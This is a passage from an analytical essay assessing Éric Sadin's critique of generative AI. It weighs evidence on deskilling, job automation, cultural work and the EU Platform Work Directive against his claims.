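Neither Norwegian group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding figure in Poland was 0.69. The trial therefore does not rule out a moderate lasting loss, but it makes one as large as the Polish fall unlikely, at least for larger polyps. The result for the novices is less certain, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and all seven had gained experience in the meantime, which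 could hide a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. That would weaken Sadin's claim that the loss is irreversible. He could answer that a hospital that has paid for the software will keep using it, and that doctors who train there may never learn to work without it. A profession can lose a skill this way even if every member could have kept it. This argument is better than the adage because it rests on what institutions do and on who gets to practise the skill.

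The little evidence on trainees doesn't yet support Sadin's view. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that using AI in initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Their study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so it is weak evidence for either side. If the danger comes from a lack of practice, a hospital can reduce it by scheduling days without AI, as the Polish centres did for their trial.

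### Was there ever so much to lose?

Navarro thinks Sadin sometimes idealises a "humanist" past before the world of machines. Navarro's example is the old French school with its chalk and blackboard. It trained critical minds, but it also drilled and beat children into accepting an unequal society, and some teachers around 1900 taught patriotism by having pupils carry rulers on their shoulders like rifles.

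Sadin isn't nostalgic for the recent past, at least. He describes the prosperous decades after 1945 as the time when people joyfully accepted dispossession on a large scale. His good period must then lie before the steam engine, when far more Europeans were farm labourers than craftsmen in close communities. He could drop the history and say only that people should be able to use their faculties, whether or not their ancestors could. That would meet Navarro's objection, but he would then be defending an ideal that most people have never enjoyed instead of describing a decline.

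Besonías applies the point about progress to Sadin himself, writing that if Sadin comes from a working-class family, then without technical progress he might be spending twelve hours a day down a mine, with no public platform for his criticism. Sadin does acknowledge the gains, since he includes housing, holidays and public services in the tacit contract. He thinks people sacrificed too much for them, but he never says which of them he would give up.

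The people in Sadin's book are also not quite the passive victims that Besonías finds there. In Sadin's fable the nightingales rush to the automata, and he calls the public's indifference to generative AI "culpable in the highest degree". If anything, he blames people too much, including employees who had no choice. Besonías's other objection, that tools free the mind for new tasks and that human beings are too restless to sit idle, is stronger. As a teacher, he sees pupils who were absorbed in their phones a few hours earlier become engaged in class when they have motivation and a suitable setting. He calls the adolescent selective, not stupid. This is only one teacher's impression, but the fable is not evidence against it, because Sadin chose to write nightingales who never find anything else to do with their time.

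## The automation of office and service jobs, and what Sadin wants done

People who hand their tasks to AI may well find other things to do, but most also need a wage. In 2020, according to Cortes, Sadin was more worried about the new organisation of work than about the job losses predicted by the robotics writer Martin Ford. He accepted that people and machines could complement each other, but said the question should be asked again in five years, when everything would be different. In the third part of *Le Désert de nous-mêmes*, published five years later, he announces the "integral automation" of work.

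He had already discussed job loss in the May 2020 interview that IHU Unisinos published, where he compared AI with the factory automation of the 1970s. In his account, there was at least a good reason for the earlier automation, because machines took over jobs that were dangerous or bad for workers' health. Now, he said, they replace people in occupations that take years of study and that many entered with passion.

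The contrast fits robots that weld and spray paint, but it is too simple, because computers also began to replace newspaper typesetters in the 1970s. Typesetters had served long apprenticeships, and publishers wanted to produce newspapers more cheaply rather than to protect printers' health.

### A crime against *Homo faber*

Sadin seems to have made his criticism harsher while finishing the book. In the advance sheet from L'Échappée, his French publisher, the third part is about the extension of "cognitive technologies" and the "offence" they do to *Homo faber*. The Spanish edition refers to integral automation instead of an extension, and calls the offence a crime.

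One chapter takes its title from the last line of Michel Foucault's *Les Mots et les choses* (1966), where Foucault imagines man vanishing like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea. He meant that a particular concept of "man", which he considered recent, might disappear. Foucault is usually called an antihumanist, so his image is a little odd as the title of a chapter defending human work.

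The charge is separate from the fear of unemployment. If governments paid a comfortable income to everyone who lost a job, they would solve much of the problem of unemployment but would not address the charge, because people would still have lost the activity through which, in Sadin's view, they become themselves.

Office work is less clearly that kind of activity. According to À contretemps, Sadin returns to the warnings of Hannah Arendt, who distinguished labour from work in *The Human Condition* (1958). Labour keeps life going but leaves nothing lasting, whereas work produces durable things and is done by *Homo faber*. An employee who processes insurance claims probably isn't *Homo faber* in this sense, though a carpenter clearly is.

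Some office workers appear to agree. *Le travail intellectuel est-il en train de devenir vain ?* (Guillaud, 2026) discusses an essay by Aaron Horwath, the head of AI at a technology company. Horwath hears more and more of his peers say they want to "make something" and talk of pottery, painting, crochet or life on a farm. He describes a sudden impression that knowledge work is meaningless and perhaps always was.

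Horwath's evidence is conversation among colleagues, but it is still a problem for Sadin. These people feel the need Sadin describes to make things, yet their jobs may never have satisfied it. If so, automation would take away their salary and status, which is serious, but not the part of their lives in which they make things. The gardener who lost his educational panels supports Sadin's charge much better than the claims processor does, and the charge would be stronger if Sadin said which office jobs resemble the gardener's.

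### Why he expects no new jobs

In the October 2025 interview with Libération, Sadin forecast the end of "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new technology destroys jobs but also creates new occupations. Sadin grants that this has often been true. But more than 70% of the world's jobs, he says, are now in services, and most of them require intellectual and creative abilities. Generative AI can do a growing number of these tasks much faster, supposedly more reliably and eventually at lower cost. When farms and factories needed fewer people, offices could hire those who lost their jobs. Displaced office workers would need a fourth, "quaternary" sector to move into, which Sadin says doesn't exist.

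Sadin's figure of 70% is too high for the world as a whole. Services account for about half of world employment, according to World Bank data based on International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates. His figure is roughly right for rich countries such as France. In his book, Sadin is more careful and says only that services are "still" the majority of work.

His description of these jobs is a bigger problem. The tertiary sector includes cleaners, cooks, hairdressers and security guards, as well as couriers and ride-app drivers. A system that writes text can't do physical work such as cleaning a hotel room. Sadin expects humanoid robots run by generative AI to take on many everyday tasks soon. His forecast for services as a whole depends on those robots as well as on chatbots, but in the interview he treats the robots as a separate subject.

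Even without a fourth sector, new jobs can appear in the existing ones, as web design did in services in the 1990s. *Sobrará trabajo y faltarán trabajadores* (Ruiz González, 2026) presents a forecast in which automation could remove the demand for 36 million jobs while the economy generates more than 41 million. According to the forecast, which relies partly on the ageing of the population, the difficulty of the next decade will be moving people between jobs, not a shortage of jobs. This is only a forecast, and Sadin could reply that a translator of fifty does not easily become a nurse. He would be right, but that objection concerns the kind of work available, and he has claimed that there will be none.

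In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter described creative destruction as the process by which new products, methods and firms displace old ones. He never promised that job gains would balance the losses. An AI company that ruins a translation agency fits his description, whatever happens to the translators. Sadin is attacking a more comforting version of the idea that is popular in politics. The economist Axelle Arquié told a hearing at the French Assemblée nationale that creative destruction is the dominant scenario in political debate, while the media favour the scenario of mass job destruction. She recommended humility and considering more than one scenario.

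### Tasks done and jobs lost

Sadin moves quickly from the tasks AI can do to the jobs people will lose. The jurist Grégoire Loiseau, speaking at an event held by DG Trésor, the French Treasury, insisted that AI replaces tasks, not jobs. El Español's *¿Por qué la IA no ha destruido aún miles de puestos?* (2026) similarly argues that there is still no job in which AI systematically handles every task.

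An employer can still cut jobs without fully automating any of them. If ten employees each hand over 40% of their tasks to AI, six could do the remaining work. The company could also keep all ten and sell more. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) covers both AI replacing workers and productivity gains raising demand for labour, and describes the net effect as still uncertain.

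In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025, the month Sadin's book appeared), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents whole, real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. This low score is weak evidence against a forecast about the years ahead, because AI systems have often improved quickly on tests of this kind.

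However, somebody has to decide what to ask for in a freelance project's brief and notice when the work isn't good enough. A design agency may therefore still need designers, though perhaps fewer.

Sadin spoke to Libération of a "jobs apocalypse" among white-collar workers, with jobs disappearing by the hundred thousand. He gave no source for the number, and AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, and many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut some of these jobs even without AI. But layoff counts leave out people whom companies never hire, such as graduates who trained for office careers and find no openings.

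Simonetti (2026), in *El futuro del empleo en la Argentina del pasado*, cites an ILO projection of 4.9% world unemployment for 2026 and concludes that technology is not, for now, eliminating jobs on a mass scale. But a world average would hardly change if one country lost a million office jobs, so it is little use for detecting a slow loss in particular occupations.

Pralong (2026), in *L'IA ne supprime pas les emplois, elle trie les travailleurs*, argues that AI changes work more than it destroys it, but risks a harsher selection between people who fit the new jobs and people who don't. If so, the danger is more in who gets hired than in the total number of jobs. Novices gained most from an AI assistant in the customer-support experiments, but that benefit would not reach novices whom the company never hires.

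Jobs may change more slowly than AI's test scores. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects depend on how fast people and organisations adopt it, which they expect to take decades even if its capabilities improve quickly. A company that wants to replace its accounts department has to change its procedures, reassign responsibility and persuade its auditors, none of which gets much easier when a new model comes out. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is much simpler, so slow adoption may protect current employees better than applicants.

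### The special case of culture

Sadin also told Libération that literary translators, dubbing actors, animation directors, photographers, graphic designers and composers were at risk. He thinks employers may replace them, but audiences may also stop needing them, because everyone will eventually generate private novels, series and music to suit their own tastes. He calls this "self literature" and "self cinema".

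According to Diario Jornada's *Éric Sadin advierte que la IA amenaza a los escritores* (2026), Sadin thinks the figure of the author could disappear in the early 2030s. This is one of his few predictions with a date, but his own definition of art gives some reason to doubt it. He understands art as an interest in the singularity of another person, and a story that readers order for themselves won't satisfy that interest. Authors could then survive in smaller numbers, which would still hurt most people who write for a living.

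Tronçon, in *L'avènement de l'IA dans les industries culturelles et créatives*, goes further and treats three claims about generative AI in the cultural and creative industries as myths: that jobs and occupations will disappear, that skills will become obsolete, and that productivity will rise. Tronçon looks at how generative AI enters existing working groups and hopes that people will take collective control of it, a possibility in which Sadin shows little interest.

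### A coalition of four

Sadin rejects the fashionable word "technofascism". He told Libération that fascism is a century old and imposes a single authoritarian order, whereas AI spreads through a coalition of interests. Technology companies build the systems for profit. Politicians support them because they imagine digital innovation as the bright future of capitalism. Businesses and public institutions use them to cut costs, and billions of people enjoy an easier life and endless distraction. He considers it childish to blame only the "big bad wolves" of technology.

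This account is better than the fable of the nightingales because it includes the employer. Carbonell's companies, which use AI to degrade work, would be the third member of the coalition. But Sadin lists the four members as if they had comparable power. A translator who asks a chatbot for a recipe and the publisher who stops commissioning her both belong to the coalition, but only the publisher can end her career.

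Sadin is severe with individual users of AI. The headline of Perfil's *Éric Sadin* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody can be anticapitalist, or refuse to fly, and then use ChatGPT or Claude. The comparison with flying works for private use but works badly for an employee whose manager has told her to use Claude, because refusing could put her job at risk and refusing a holiday flight wouldn't.

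The counter-summit of February 2025 dealt with people in her position. Sadin invited private-sector and public-sector employees, journalists and people from the arts, among others, to testify about their work. He says they revealed the other side of the official summit, where employers treat human beings as "a mere accounting variable". By his account, the day was intense and the crowd large, but the momentum then collapsed, so he ended his book with a practical guide to action.

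### Two or three years

The guide contains seven demands, which Sadin regards as untouchable, and seven types of action. He told Libération that they are meant to help people in many areas of society take part in decisions that concern them instead of being passive spectators. He said there were "two or three years" to act before automation became entrenched and it was permanently too late. Counting from October 2025, that period ends between late 2027 and late 2028.

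Sadin's proposals have changed in tone. In 2020 he told Cortes that each person had to decide how much control to accept, and stop when they noticed they were losing the power to decide. In its advance sheet, L'Échappée promised a chapter in favour of "a Luddism of our time", a reference to the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. That title is not in the contents of the Spanish edition, which ends instead with "our conscience in actions". In the introduction, Sadin imagines politicians calling for an outright ban on generative AI and regrets that none did.

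Sébastien Navarro, reviewing the book for À contretemps, senses that Sadin no longer really believes in his own demands. This is understandable, because Sadin also says that people never recover what they give up. The two positions are compatible if the demands are meant to prevent further losses, but a reader who believes that past losses are permanent may not feel much like organising. Besonías complains more generally that Sadin's picture of AI is paralysing. He would rather ask what people could do with AI for themselves and others.

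Sadin doesn't explain why the limit should be two or three years. Navarro remarks in the review that machines work around the clock and never strike, which suggests a reason. Employees can resist automation only while their employer still needs them, so their bargaining power shrinks as the systems improve. This is a good argument for acting early, but not for a particular deadline. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, many workers will have longer than Sadin thinks.

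### Is regulation an illusion?

Sadin devotes a chapter to "the great illusion of regulation". One reason to distrust regulation, on his account, is that the politicians who would write the rules belong to the coalition he describes. The European Union's Platform Work Directive is a fair test of this view because it covers the couriers and drivers he lists. The EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

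The directive covers companies that organise work through an app or website. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls people, the law must presume they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review.

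These rules address much of Sadin's complaint about the coercive stage. A courier whose account the platform has closed would have a person to argue with, unlike the applicant facing the animated penguin. The rules don't give couriers control over delivery times, but they do require platforms to assess the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

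An EU directive binds states, so a courier can't normally rely on it directly against a private company if her country is late in passing the law that implements it. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but this route is slower and less certain for someone who has just lost her income.

Even if governments implement the directive on time, it won't apply to an ordinary warehouse or insurance office, or stop a company from replacing its staff with software. Sadin therefore has some grounds for calling regulation of office automation an illusion, at least where this law is concerned. But he can't dismiss regulation altogether, because a ban on generative AI would also be regulation, as would the international agreement to protect literary creation that Diario Jornada reports he now proposes.
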